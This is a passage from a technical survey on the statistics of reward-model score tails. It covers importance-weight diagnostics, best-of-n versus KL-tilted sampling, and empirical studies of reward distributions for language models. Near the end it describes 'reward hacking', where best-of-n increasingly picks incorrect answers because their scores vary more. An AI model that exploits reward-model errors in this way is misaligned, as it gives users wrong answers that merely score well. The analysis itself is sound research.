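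An exponential tail is much worse. With rate 1 and λ = 0.9, the KL is 6.7 nats and s is 9. About 40% of the tilted responses score above the one-in-10,000 level, and lowering this share to 5% would take about 10¹³ samples. So log n is only an upper limit on the KL at which estimates are accurate, and the actual limit is often much lower. For normal rewards and 10,000 samples, ordinary standard errors are valid only up to about 2.3 nats.

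### Diagnostics based on the weights

The effective sample size (ESS) is 1/Σwᵢ², where the wᵢ are the normalised weights. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the KL of the exact tilt from the paper's n-sample approximation is at most log(1 + CV²/n), where CV is the standard deviation of exp(λr) divided by its mean. The ESS estimates n/(1 + CV²), and if the true value of that quantity is 100, the KL is at most about 0.01 nats.

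A sample that misses the largest weights also underestimates CV. For standard normal rewards with λ = 3 and n = 10,000, the true n/(1 + CV²) is 1.2, but a typical sample gives an ESS of a few dozen. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is likely to fall below any chosen tolerance at some n that doesn't depend on the distributions, even though some distributions need far more samples than others. In one of their examples, the reward is in effect the number of good tokens in a response of 100, and tilting raises the share of good tokens from 50% to 70%, which gives a KL of 8.2 nats. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small at every n up to a million, including values at which the estimate itself is badly wrong.

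*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size (ESS) based on KL instead of variance: n divided by the exponential of the estimated KL. The logarithm of this ESS is log n minus the estimated KL, which is the number of nats left before the log n limit. But the KL estimate depends on the same weights, and Chatterjee and Diaconis expect such measures to have similar problems.

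They recommend checking the largest observation's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and give 0.01 as an example of a small enough value. They prove that this share must be small whenever the estimate is accurate. A small share usually means the estimate is accurate, but not always. Suppose there are a million equally likely responses, and after tilting, one has half of the probability and the others share the rest equally. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss that one, and every response in the sample will have the same weight, so both the ESS and the largest share will look perfect.

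Another check is whether log M̂(λ) settles as n doubles. If the weights follow a power law with shape k above 1, their mean is infinite and their sum grows like nᵏ, so log M̂(λ) typically rises by (k − 1)·log 2 with each doubling, or 0.35 nats for k = 1.5. But the estimate can also drift upward when M(λ) is finite. For standard normal rewards with λ = 4, going from 10,000 to 20,000 samples typically raises it by about 0.15 nats, and the random variation between samples is larger than this rise.

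### The Pareto shape of the weights

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit the generalised Pareto law from the previous section to the largest weights instead of the rewards in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. They use the top 3√n weights (300 for 10,000 samples), or the top fifth if that is fewer, and call the fitted shape parameter k.

For an exponential reward tail S(t) = exp(−μt), we can calculate k exactly. The unnormalised weight exp(λr) exceeds x when r exceeds log(x)/λ, which has probability

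exp(−μ·log(x)/λ) = x^(−μ/λ).

The weights have a power-law tail with k = λ/μ. Their variance is finite if k is below 1/2, and their mean, M(λ), is finite if k is below 1, so the tilt exists only for λ below μ. One simulation by Vehtari and colleagues reweights exponential samples of rate θ to rate 1, which amounts to tilting with μ = θ and λ = θ − 1. The variance becomes infinite when θ reaches 2, where k = 1/2.

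"Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" recommends a warning when the fitted k exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀ n for sample sizes n below about 2,000. For an exponential reward tail, the share of tilted probability above the one-in-n level is n^(k−1), which is exactly 10% at the small-sample limit. The paper also treats k as a description of the sample, meaning that the weights look as though they came from a distribution with that shape, even if the true weights are bounded. The diagnostic therefore suits rewards on real text, which always have a maximum.

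For a general tail, the shape of the weights at reward level t is

k(t) = λ/I′(t) + ξ(t),

where ξ(t) is the local extreme-value index of the rewards from the previous section. For an exponential tail this is λ/μ at every level. For exp(−√t), I′(t) falls towards zero, so k(t) eventually rises without limit at any positive λ. For a normal tail, I′(t) keeps growing and k(t) falls to zero, but so slowly that a sample can give a high k even though M(λ) is finite. The table gives typical values for 10,000 standard normal rewards.

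| Tilt strength λ | KL of the tilt (nats) | Tilted responses above the one-in-10,000 level | Largest weight | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4% | 3% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 24% | 12% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 61% | 27% | 1.3 |

Limit theorems that Rohwer and colleagues cite imply that for normal rewards and very large samples, the sum of the weights behaves as if k were λ divided by the value of λ at the break, a ratio that equals 1 at the break. At ordinary sample sizes the fitted k reaches 1 at a smaller λ, about 3.2 for 10,000 samples, because the fit includes less extreme rewards. A k near 1 can therefore mean either that the MGF is infinite or that the sample is too small.

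In principle, more data would separate the two explanations. For a normal reward with λ = 3, the fitted k drops from about 0.9 at 10,000 samples to about 0.8 at a million, while for an exponential tail with λ/μ = 0.9 it stays at 0.9. But the standard error of k is about 0.1 at 10,000 samples, so this comparison needs a lot of data. In an earlier version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) compared three pairs of distributions whose weights gave k between 0.64 and 0.66 with 100 draws. With many more draws, k was 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. Distinguishing the cases by the curvature of the reward tail usually takes fewer samples.

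The Hill estimator gives misleading results on rewards because their zero point is arbitrary, but it doesn't have this problem when applied to the weights. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every unnormalised weight by the same factor, so the ratios used by the estimator stay the same. For the weights, Hill's formula reduces to λ times the average amount by which rewards above the threshold exceed it, or that average divided by β. A developer can therefore make a rough check without fitting a model. If the rewards in the top 1% exceed the 1% threshold by 0.34 on average, as standard normal rewards do, a β near or below 0.34 is too low for the sample to support.

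### Formal tests for infinite moments

Vehtari and colleagues describe tests by Monahan (1993) and by Koopman and colleagues (2009) for whether k is below 1/2, and therefore whether the weights have a finite variance. We can check for a finite mean by running such a test at half the tilt strength, since exp(λr/2) has a finite variance exactly when exp(λr) has a finite mean. Trapani (2016) gives another test for infinite moments.

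No such test can rule out a heavy tail that begins beyond the largest observation. For real text, we already know that every moment is finite without running a test. A test can at most show that the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range the sample covers. Vehtari and colleagues find the fitted value of k more useful than a yes-or-no test, because accuracy declines gradually as k rises rather than abruptly at 1/2.

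### A procedure for one prompt

A developer can combine these checks into a procedure that predicts whether best-of-n and tilting will reach similar mean rewards at the same KL. Its inputs are a prompt, a base policy, a reward model and either β or a KL budget. Here n is the sample size, and N is the number of draws in best-of-n. The 5% and 85% cutoffs are conventions that the developer can change.

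1. Draw n responses to the prompt from the base policy, using the decoding settings of the planned run, and score them.
2. Set λ = 1/β and calculate the weights wᵢ, the tilted mean reward Σ wᵢrᵢ and the KL estimate Σ wᵢ log(n·wᵢ). If the input is a KL budget, raise λ until the KL estimate matches it. If the budget is above log n, return "beyond the sample".
3. Fit k to the largest 3√n weights. If k is below 0.7 and no response has more than 5% of the weight, go to step 4. Otherwise, go to step 5.
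4. Find the N for which log N − (N − 1)/N equals the estimated KL. Estimate the mean reward of best-of-N by weighting each sampled score in proportion to u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the sample that scores lower. If best-of-N achieves at least 85% of the tilt's gain over the base policy's mean, return "agree". Otherwise, return "diverge".
5. Calculate the gap ratio from the previous section, which is at most 2 for a log-concave tail. For 10,000 responses, tail costs of 1.5, 3 and 6 nats leave about 25 scores above the highest level. If k is more than two standard errors above 1 and the ratio is not clearly below 2, return "diverge". Otherwise, return "beyond the sample".

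For 10,000 standard normal rewards with β = 0.5, a typical sample gives k ≈ 0.6 and a largest weight of 3%, so the procedure goes to step 4. The estimated tilt has a mean reward of 1.95 and a KL of 1.92 nats. The best of 17 or 18 draws has the same KL and a mean reward of 1.81, which is 93% of the tilt's gain, so the verdict is "agree".

With β = 0.25, the same rewards give k ≈ 1.3 and a largest weight of 27%. The gap ratio is about 1.3, clearly below 2, so the high k may only reflect a shortage of samples. The procedure returns "beyond the sample", although the two methods would give similar mean rewards.

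Now suppose the rewards have the tail exp(−√t) and β is 5. In a typical sample of 10,000, one response has about 95% of the weight. The estimated tilt has a mean reward of about 91, close to the sample maximum, and a KL of 8.9 nats, close to the limit of 9.2. The fitted k is around 2, with a standard error below 0.2, and the gap ratio is about 4. The verdict is "diverge", which is correct because no tilt exists.

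The procedure is less conclusive for the same tail at β = 10, where k is about 1.2 with a standard error of 0.13. This is not clearly above 1, so the verdict is "beyond the sample". With 100,000 responses, k would be about 1.4 with a standard error of 0.08, and the verdict would change to "diverge".

Step 4 can return "diverge" even when the MGF is finite. For an exponential tail of rate 1 with β = 1.5, k is 0.67, so the sample supports the estimate. At a KL of 0.9 nats, the tilt raises the mean reward by 2.0 while best-of-N raises it by only 1.4, so step 4 returns "diverge".

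The procedure can wrongly return "agree" if a rare group of responses scores far above everything in the sample. The earlier two-bump example passes every check at β = 1, although half of the tilted responses come from the unseen second bump. We can calculate how high such a group would have to score. With 95% confidence, the responses that score above the sample maximum have a total base probability of at most 3/n. They can therefore take half of the tilted probability only if some of them score above

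(log M̂(λ) + log(n/3))/λ.

For the normal rewards with β = 0.5, this is about 5. If the reward model can't give a score above 5, or the developer caps it there, unseen responses can't dominate the tilt. Without such a cap, the developer needs another way to look for high-scoring responses, such as a search that optimises the reward directly.

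## Observation: reward tails measured by sampling language models

Kwa and colleagues appear to have made the first direct measurement of the tails of real reward models. They chose two open models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. One was a small OpenAssistant model built on the language model Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, wrote at temperature 1. (The paper's description of its methods once names Llama as the second scorer of the random tokens, but its results and plots name Starling.)

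### Near-normal scores and one ambiguous case

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on the Llama texts were also roughly normal, with a left skew. The exponential quantile plot of the Starling scores bent downwards, as it does for a log-concave tail. The Hill estimate should settle on one value if the tail follows a power law, but for these scores it never did.

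Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a single peak, a slight right skew and an upper tail heavier than that of a normal distribution. The exponential quantile plot had one outlier and was compatible with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues call the result ambiguous, although they consider the Hill estimate consistent with a light tail.

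The outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the largest of 30,000 scores will lie at least three nats' worth of reward above the line in about one sample in twenty. The Hill estimate of 0.20 is no stronger evidence, because it depends on where zero falls on the score scale. The power law S(t) = t⁻⁵, for which no tilt exists, has an index of 0.20, but normal rewards with a mean 0.9 standard deviations below zero would also give an estimate of about 0.20 on their top 1%.

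The same 30,000 scores would probably have been enough to settle the question with the gap ratio, which is 2 for an exponential tail and higher for a heavy one. With tail costs of 1.75, 3.5 and 7 nats, about 27 scores would lie above the highest level, so the ratio's standard error for an exponential tail would be only about 0.1.

### Why random tokens are the wrong base policy

Even a clear answer for random tokens would reveal little about best-of-n or KL-regularised reinforcement learning, because nobody starts either method from a random policy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform sampler gives each token a log-probability of −10.4. If fluent text has an entropy of about 2 nats per token, a policy that writes 1,024 fluent tokens has a KL of about 8,600 nats from the uniform sampler, whereas best-of-30,000 has a KL of only 9.3 nats. The highest-scoring strings in the sample are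 therefore still gibberish, and the measured tail only describes how the reward model ranks such strings.

The near-normal shape of the Pythia model's scores may also have a simple explanation. A score that depends a little on each of 1,024 independent tokens tends to be normally distributed. This argument doesn't carry over to real text, because its tokens depend on each other.

Kwa and colleagues agree that Llama is the more reasonable base policy, and they conclude from its outputs that Starling is probably light-tailed for their purposes. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences, and found no very large rewards that way either.

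### What the pooled Llama sample leaves open

Llama started each text from five random tokens instead of a user's question, so the sample appears to contain about one continuation for each of thousands of different starts. Best-of-n and tilting both act on the reward distribution for a single prompt, which can differ from the distribution across all these starts.

The pooled tail looked light, but some of the starts could still have heavy tails. If a start supplies a share w of the texts, its log tail probability can exceed the pooled one by up to log(1/w). For a start that supplies one text in 16,000, this is 9.7 nats, which is as far into the tail as the whole sample reaches. If 1% of the starts had heavy tails, they would supply about 160 texts, probably too few to bend the plots noticeably unless their scores were far above the rest.

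The sample size also limits what the plots can show about the mixture itself. At a negative log tail probability of 6.9 nats, about 16 of the 16,000 scores lie above the threshold, which is enough to measure that quantity to within about half a nat. Up to that level, the downward bend suggests that best-of-n and tilting would reach similar mean rewards. For roughly normal rewards, direct estimates of the tilt from a sample of this size have reliable standard errors only up to a KL of about 2.4 nats.

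The sample could also have missed a rare group of high-scoring texts. With 95% confidence, texts that score above the sample maximum make up at most one in 5,300 outputs. A second bump like the one in the theoretical example, which held one response in 485 million, would be far below that limit. The Llama texts were also at most 133 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about the scores of longer responses.

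Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution or check whether its fitted shape was stable across thresholds. This omission probably matters little for the Llama texts, since a quantile plot is enough to show a large departure from log-concavity. It matters more for Starling on random tokens, where the plots disagreed.

### Separate estimates for 500 prompts

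Hsu and colleagues estimated a separate tail index for each prompt instead of pooling. They used 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions. The base policy was a version of Pythia 1.4B fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, and the reward model was apparently a 3B model built on Llama. They sampled at temperature 1 without top-p truncation, so the responses came from the model's full distribution, apart from a limit of 512 tokens.

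Their index κ is the Hill estimate for the gap to the maximum reward of 1. It uses the √1,024 = 32 highest rewards for each prompt. The estimates varied widely between prompts. Each has a standard error of about 18% of κ, so if every prompt had the same true κ, 500 estimates would range from roughly half to one and a half times that value. A wider spread reflects real differences between prompts.

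Those differences don't affect whether the MGF is finite, because every reward has a ceiling of 1. The tail function in the model of Hsu and colleagues is

S(t) = (1 − t)^(1/κ)

for rewards t between 0 and 1, and the tails they call heavy are those with a large κ. At κ = 2, 10% of responses score above 0.99. At κ = 0.1, only 1% score above 0.37.

Under this model the tail cost is I(t) = −log(1 − t)/κ, which is convex whatever the value of κ. The tail is therefore log-concave on every prompt, and best-of-n and tilting should reach similar mean rewards. They agree most closely on the prompts that Hsu and colleagues call heavy-tailed, as a comparison at the KL of best-of-16 (1.84 nats) shows:

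| κ | Mean reward of the base policy | Mean under best-of-16 | Mean under the tilt | Share of the tilt's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Nearly 100% |

Best-of-16 falls further behind at small κ because most rewards lie far below the ceiling and their distribution is close to exponential.

However, the log-concavity is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The Hill formula returns a positive κ for any rewards below 1, so it would assign a log-concave tail even to a prompt whose tail cost has a large bulge. A bounded score can have such a bulge. In Zhou's toxicity data, fits to the top 5% of the probabilities gave positive indices, which suggests that the tail cost was concave there, but the cost must rise steeply again near the maximum of 1. For one language model, 14% of the scores in the top 1% were above 0.9. This pattern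 suggests a bulge, although the data are pooled across prompts.

Some of the variation in κ may also come from differences in average reward. Suppose the rewards for two prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the mean is 0.3 for the first prompt and 0.6 for the second. The top 32 of 1,024 rewards would give κ ≈ 0.08 for the first prompt and 0.23 for the second, only because the second prompt's rewards are closer to the ceiling.

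Hsu and colleagues use κ to set the weights in their selection rule, not to predict whether best-of-n and tilting diverge. The weights approach exponential growth with reward when κ is small, as in tilting, and only linear growth when κ is large, to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. In the plot of the 500 estimates, the midpoint between these two weightings is κ = 0.1, so the two normal prompts above would fall on opposite sides of it.

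The paper warns that the Hill estimate can have high variance with fewer than 50 responses and can be misleading when the reward distribution has several peaks. In an appendix, the authors suggest more optimistically that about 50 responses are enough to move the selection rule in the right direction. With 50 responses, the estimate would use only the top seven rewards and have a standard error of about 38% of κ.

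### The shape of rewards for individual prompts

Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *AdaBoN*, plotted histograms of the rewards for individual prompts from three datasets. They paired each of four language models with each of three reward models, nearly all of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across all 12 pairs, the distributions were mostly smooth, with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. When the reward model ArmoRM scored responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vast majority of the distributions were left-skewed.

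A peak large enough to see in a histogram can make best-of-n and tilting diverge only by a limited amount. If the higher peak contains a share w of the responses, the tail cost below that peak is at most about log(1/w), and a bulge there can't be taller than the tail cost. For a peak with 5% of the responses, the limit is about 3 nats. The two-bump example produced a much larger divergence because its upper bump was too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

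Raman and colleagues wanted to predict which prompts would benefit most from additional samples in best-of-n. In their main experiments, they first drew 90 responses per prompt and modelled the reward distribution with a kernel density estimate, which replaces each observed reward with a small normal curve. For most pairs and datasets, this method allocated samples better than fitting a single normal or skew-normal distribution.

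This suggests that one normal curve often describes a prompt's rewards poorly, but it is only a weak test of the tail. A kernel estimate made of normal curves always falls off like a normal tail beyond the highest observed reward, whatever the shape of the true tail. A sample of 90 responses also reaches a tail cost of only 4.5 nats.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled many more responses per prompt, with 8,192 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 128 prompts. It concludes that optimising a reward resembles choosing among independent normal variables using noisy preferences.

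Aouad and colleagues' evidence that gold rewards are normal is indirect. They used a 70B "gold" reward model to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach. If gold rewards are normal, their theory implies that this peak grows roughly like √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A similar argument for exponential rewards would allow growth like log M, so comparing the measured peaks with these two curves gives some information about the tail.

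The comparison favours the normal tail only slightly. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the largest proxy, with tilting in place of best-of-n, the figures were 97.0% and 96.3%, a significant difference. Over this range of M, the two curves have nearly the same shape when their scale and starting point are free to vary. The results also average the gold reward over 128 prompts, whereas a tilt depends on the tail of the proxy reward on each prompt.

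### Rewards with only a few values

Developers often score answers to mathematics and programming tasks with a verifier that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. These rewards have no smooth tail to fit. Best-of-n (with ties broken at random) and tilting both preserve the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards, so they can change only the total share of correct responses. A best-of-n policy and a tilted policy with the same share are therefore identical.

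In an example by Raman and colleagues, the base policy succeeds 5% of the time on the harder of two prompts. The best of 25 draws would then be correct 72% of the time, and a tilt with λ = 3.9 would give exactly the same policy. Its KL from the base policy is 1.6 nats, but the usual formula for best-of-25 gives 2.3 because it assumes that responses never tie.

For binary rewards, best-of-n and tilting therefore give the same distribution, and so the same mean reward and true quality, whenever they have the same KL. This holds even if the verifier accepts some wrong answers, because neither method changes the proportion of wrong answers among the accepted ones.

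Using the same n on every prompt still gives a different policy from using the same β on every prompt. On a prompt with a 95% success rate, best-of-25 corresponds to a tilt with λ ≈ 72 instead of 3.9. The difference has little effect here because a tilt with λ = 3.9 already succeeds 99.9% of the time.

With a binary verifier, estimating the reward tail reduces to estimating the base policy's success rate. If none of 1,024 responses is correct, that rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Producing only correct answers would then require a KL divergence of at least 5.8 nats from the base policy, but the sample can't show whether it would require 6 or 20.

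The exact match generally disappears when a verifier can give three or more scores, such as partial credit for each test a program passes. The tail cost is then a step function, and a rare top score far above the others can act like a second bump. Raman and colleagues warn that their smooth density estimates may fail for discrete rewards. Counting how often each score occurs is simpler and assumes nothing about the shape of the reward distribution.

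### The measurements side by side

The last column of the table gives the logarithm of the sample size, which is the largest negative log tail probability that can be estimated by counting scores above a threshold. An estimate accurate to within about half a nat needs 16 scores above the threshold, which lowers this limit by 2.8 nats. For pooled samples, the limit applies to the mixture of prompts, not to any one prompt.

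| Study | Base policy | Reward model | Samples per prompt | Method | Finding | Deepest KL tested (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Random tokens | OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B | 30,000, no prompt | Histogram, normal quantile plot | Close to normal | 10.3 |
| Kwa and colleagues | Random tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000, no prompt | Quantile plots, Hill estimator | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous | 10.3 |
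| Kwa and colleagues | Llama 7B-chat | Starling 7B-alpha | About 1 per random start, 16,000 in total | Quantile plots, Hill estimator | Close to normal, left-skewed | 9.7, pooled |
| Hsu and colleagues | Fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B | Apparently a Llama-based 3B model | 1,024 | Hill estimator on the gap to the maximum | κ varies widely; the model assumes log-concavity | 6.9 |
| Raman and colleagues | Four models of about 7–8B | Three models | 90 for the density estimates | Histograms, kernel density estimates | Mostly smooth, a few peaks, sometimes skewed | 4.5 |
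| Aouad and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70B gold model, with proxies of 0.6B to 4B | 8,192 | Growth of peak gold reward with more comparisons | Average growth slightly favours a normal tail | 9.0 |
| Zhou | Four open-weight models | Toxicity classifier | 1, with 30,000 prompts | Generalised Pareto fits | Positive index for probabilities, near zero or negative after the log-odds transformation | 10.3, pooled |

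## Prediction tests: does a tail fitted to few samples forecast larger ones?

Forecasting the best reward among N responses from a much smaller sample of m is a stricter test of a tail model than checking how well it fits the sample. The model's parameters are chosen to match the sampled rewards, and most of the points that make the fit look good lie just above the threshold. The best of N rewards usually lies above every reward in the sample, where the probability of a higher reward is roughly 1/N and the model had no data to fit.

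### Forecasting from the top tenth of a sample

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that above the 80th percentile, rewards have exactly the density of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Below that percentile the distribution can have any shape, so μ and σ may not be the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards. They fit only the top 10% of rewards to stay clear of the boundary at the 80th percentile.

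Let z be the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 10%, and let h = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of a lower value. The top 10% of rewards then satisfy

mean = μ + σh,

variance = σ²(1 + zh − h²).

Here z is 1.28, h is 1.755 and the bracketed term is 0.169. Solving these equations gives μ and σ, and the forecast for the best of N rewards is μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 1,000, E(N) is 3.24, so the forecast is the mean of the top 10% plus 3.6 times their standard deviation.

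The multiplier differs for other tails. The table gives the expected best reward in standard deviations above the mean, with the mean and standard deviation both taken from the top 10%.

| True tail | Best of 65 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| exp(−√t) | 1.4 | 5.2 | 22.3 |

The three tails are almost indistinguishable at N = 65, but they are clearly different at 1,000.

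Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast error is at most a constant times

√(log N · log(1/δ)/m) + 0.9^N.

The second term covers the chance that all N draws miss the top 10%, and it is negligible by N = 100. The first term grows by only 41% as N goes from a thousand to a million. But the bound depends on the tail being normal at every level above the threshold. If the tail is exponential instead, the forecast for a million draws is too low by 3.5 of the table's standard deviations, however large m is.

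Sampling error also matters when m is small. Li and colleagues use m = 65 in the experiments with N = 1,000, so each forecast depends on six or seven rewards. Its standard error is about 0.7σ under a large-sample approximation. The expected best reward rises by only 0.9σ between 65 draws and 1,000, so a single forecast is very noisy even if the tail is normal.

### What the fits can rule out

Li and colleagues offer evidence for the normal tail from a problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, begin answers to the problem, then sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On a quantile plot of the top 20% of rewards, a truncated normal distribution gave R² values of 0.9957 and 0.9989. Normal fits to all 5,000 rewards gave 0.9851 and 0.9707.

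They also show histograms for nine more partial responses, with a normal curve fitted to the top 20% of each. The curves follow the bars well, although the rest of each distribution is often skewed or has several peaks. All eleven cases come from the same language model and reward model.

These R² values are evidence against some alternatives. If the whole top 20% were exponential, a truncated normal fit would have an R² of about 0.975, and lower still if the tail were heavier. But R² is insensitive to changes further out. If the tail were normal up to the reward that one sample in 200 exceeds, and exponential beyond it, only about 25 of 5,000 rewards would lie in the exponential part. This would lower R² by less than 0.001, less than the difference between the two reported values. But the expected best of a million draws would be 5.7σ above μ instead of 4.9σ, and no tilted distribution would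 exist for a KL coefficient β of about 0.35σ or less.

The fits make an exponential or heavier tail unlikely over most of the top 20%, but R² can't distinguish a normal tail from one that becomes heavier in the highest few dozen rewards. The 5,000 rewards per partial response were enough for a direct test, which would fit the tail to 65 of them, forecast the best of 1,000, and compare the forecast with the average best of 1,000 among the rest. Neither the fits nor the search experiments include that comparison.

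### Better search is indirect evidence

The search experiments use the forecasts to allocate samples. The algorithm generates several openings of 100 tokens each, draws m completions of each opening, forecasts the best reward each could reach, and uses the remaining budget on the most promising one. With a total budget of N = 1,000, it compares eight openings.

Each method's score is the highest reward it found for each problem, summed over all problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with the 1B model at N = 1,000, the search scored 120.2 and ordinary best-of-N scored 92.9, a difference of about 0.9 reward points per problem. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the search scored 256.0 and best-of-N scored 247.1.

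The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It gives the 7B model's best-of-1,000 score as both 247.1 and 337.9. For the 1B model, it reports a higher score for best-of-700 (119.8) than for best-of-1,000 (92.9), though more draws should raise the total.

Even if the gains are exact, they support the tail model only indirectly. The search needs to rank openings correctly, which it can do even when its forecasts are badly wrong. With a normal tail, it ranks openings by the mean of their top 10% plus 3.6 standard deviations, and with an exponential tail, by the mean plus 4.2 standard deviations. The two rules would usually choose the same opening.

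Some of the gain may not come from forecasting. When the number of openings is no larger than m, as it is at every budget in the main experiments, the algorithm first draws m complete responses and keeps the openings of the highest-scoring ones. A more informative comparison is with a search that ranks openings by mean reward. At N = 500, Li and colleagues report 61.5 for that search and 91.2 for tail-based ranking. This gap is good evidence that the upper tail matters, but it reveals little about the tail's shape.

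### A forecast check from published averages

*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), by the same authors, uses the normal tail to train models. The goal is a policy that does well under best-of-N, although training can sample only m responses per prompt. For each prompt, the method estimates the mean and standard deviation of the top 25% of rewards. The training objective is this mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple comes from the normal tail and increases with the target N.

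They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on instruction-following prompts from UltraFeedback and compared the result with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On 250 held-out prompts, the average best-of-512 reward was 0.87 higher than GRPO's when training with m = 16, and 1.52 higher with m = 64.

These gains are also weak evidence about the tail. With m = 64, the new method raised the average reward of a single response by 1.71, slightly more than it raised best-of-512. A similar gain at every N looks more like an upward shift of the whole distribution than a stretched upper tail. When Li and colleagues raised the target N from 128 to 512, the gain in best-of-512 fell from 1.52 to 0.46, although an accurate extrapolation should work best when its target matches the N in use. They attribute the drop to sampling error, which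 is plausible because each estimate uses only 16 rewards.

The paper's tables do, however, allow a real forecast test, because they list the average best-of-N reward at each power of two up to at least 256. If every prompt has a normal upper tail, this average equals the average μ plus the average σ times E(N), so it is linear in E(N). We can therefore draw a line through the values at N = 16 and N = 32 and extend it to N = 256. For an exponential tail, the average is instead linear in 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The table compares both forecasts with the published values for models trained with GRPO.

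| Setting | Observed best-of-256 | Normal forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, UltraFeedback prompts | 13.27 | 13.31 | 14.09 |
| Llama 1B, helpful-dialogue prompts | 18.35 | 18.23 | 19.12 |
| Llama 1B, UltraFeedback, Qwen-based reward model | 7.09 | 7.15 | 7.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback prompts | 22.64 | 22.60 | 23.14 |

The normal forecasts miss by at most 0.12, which is about what sampling error would produce. The exponential forecasts are all too high, by 0.46 to 0.81. In the first setting, the tables go up to N = 512, where the observed value is 14.20, the normal forecast is 14.31 and the exponential forecast is 15.52.

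The check also supports fitting only the upper tail. In the first setting, a line through the values at N = 1 and N = 2, which depend on the whole distribution, would forecast 15.7 for best-of-256 instead of 13.3.

The values at N = 16 and 32 come from hundreds of responses per prompt, so the check tests the assumed shape of the tail more than whether few samples are enough. With only 32 responses to each of the 250 prompts, the forecast for the first setting would have a standard error of roughly 0.3, still less than half the gap between the two forecasts. Averaging over prompts, like pooling them, can hide heavy tails. If one prompt in ten had an exponential tail, the average best-of-256 reward would be only about 0.08 higher, too little to notice.

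### Separate tails for right and wrong answers

A developer can forecast the best reward without knowing whether the winning response is any good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. If a share p of responses is correct, a sample of n contains about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one.

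Suppose the scores of correct responses are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect responses are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy if μ_c is greater than μ_w. As n grows, each group's highest score increases roughly like μ + σ√(2 log n), so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, whatever the means. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. Yano and colleagues call the last pattern reward hacking. It occurs when correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation. Setting the two highest scores equal gives a crossover at

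n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Even when the probability of failure tends to zero as n grows, it falls more slowly with a reward model than with a perfect checker, for which it falls exponentially in n. With normal scores and ρ = σ_c/σ_w above 1, it falls like n^−(ρ²−1), up to more slowly changing factors. The extreme-value approximation that Yano and colleagues use gives an exponent of 2(ρ − 1) instead, so at ρ = 2 it predicts 2, while the exact calculation gives 3. They acknowledge the discrepancy, which arises because the maximum of normal draws approaches its limiting distribution slowly.

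The overall reward tail alone can't predict accuracy. If half of the responses are correct, swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" leaves the distribution of scores unchanged but changes an accuracy of 80% to 20%.

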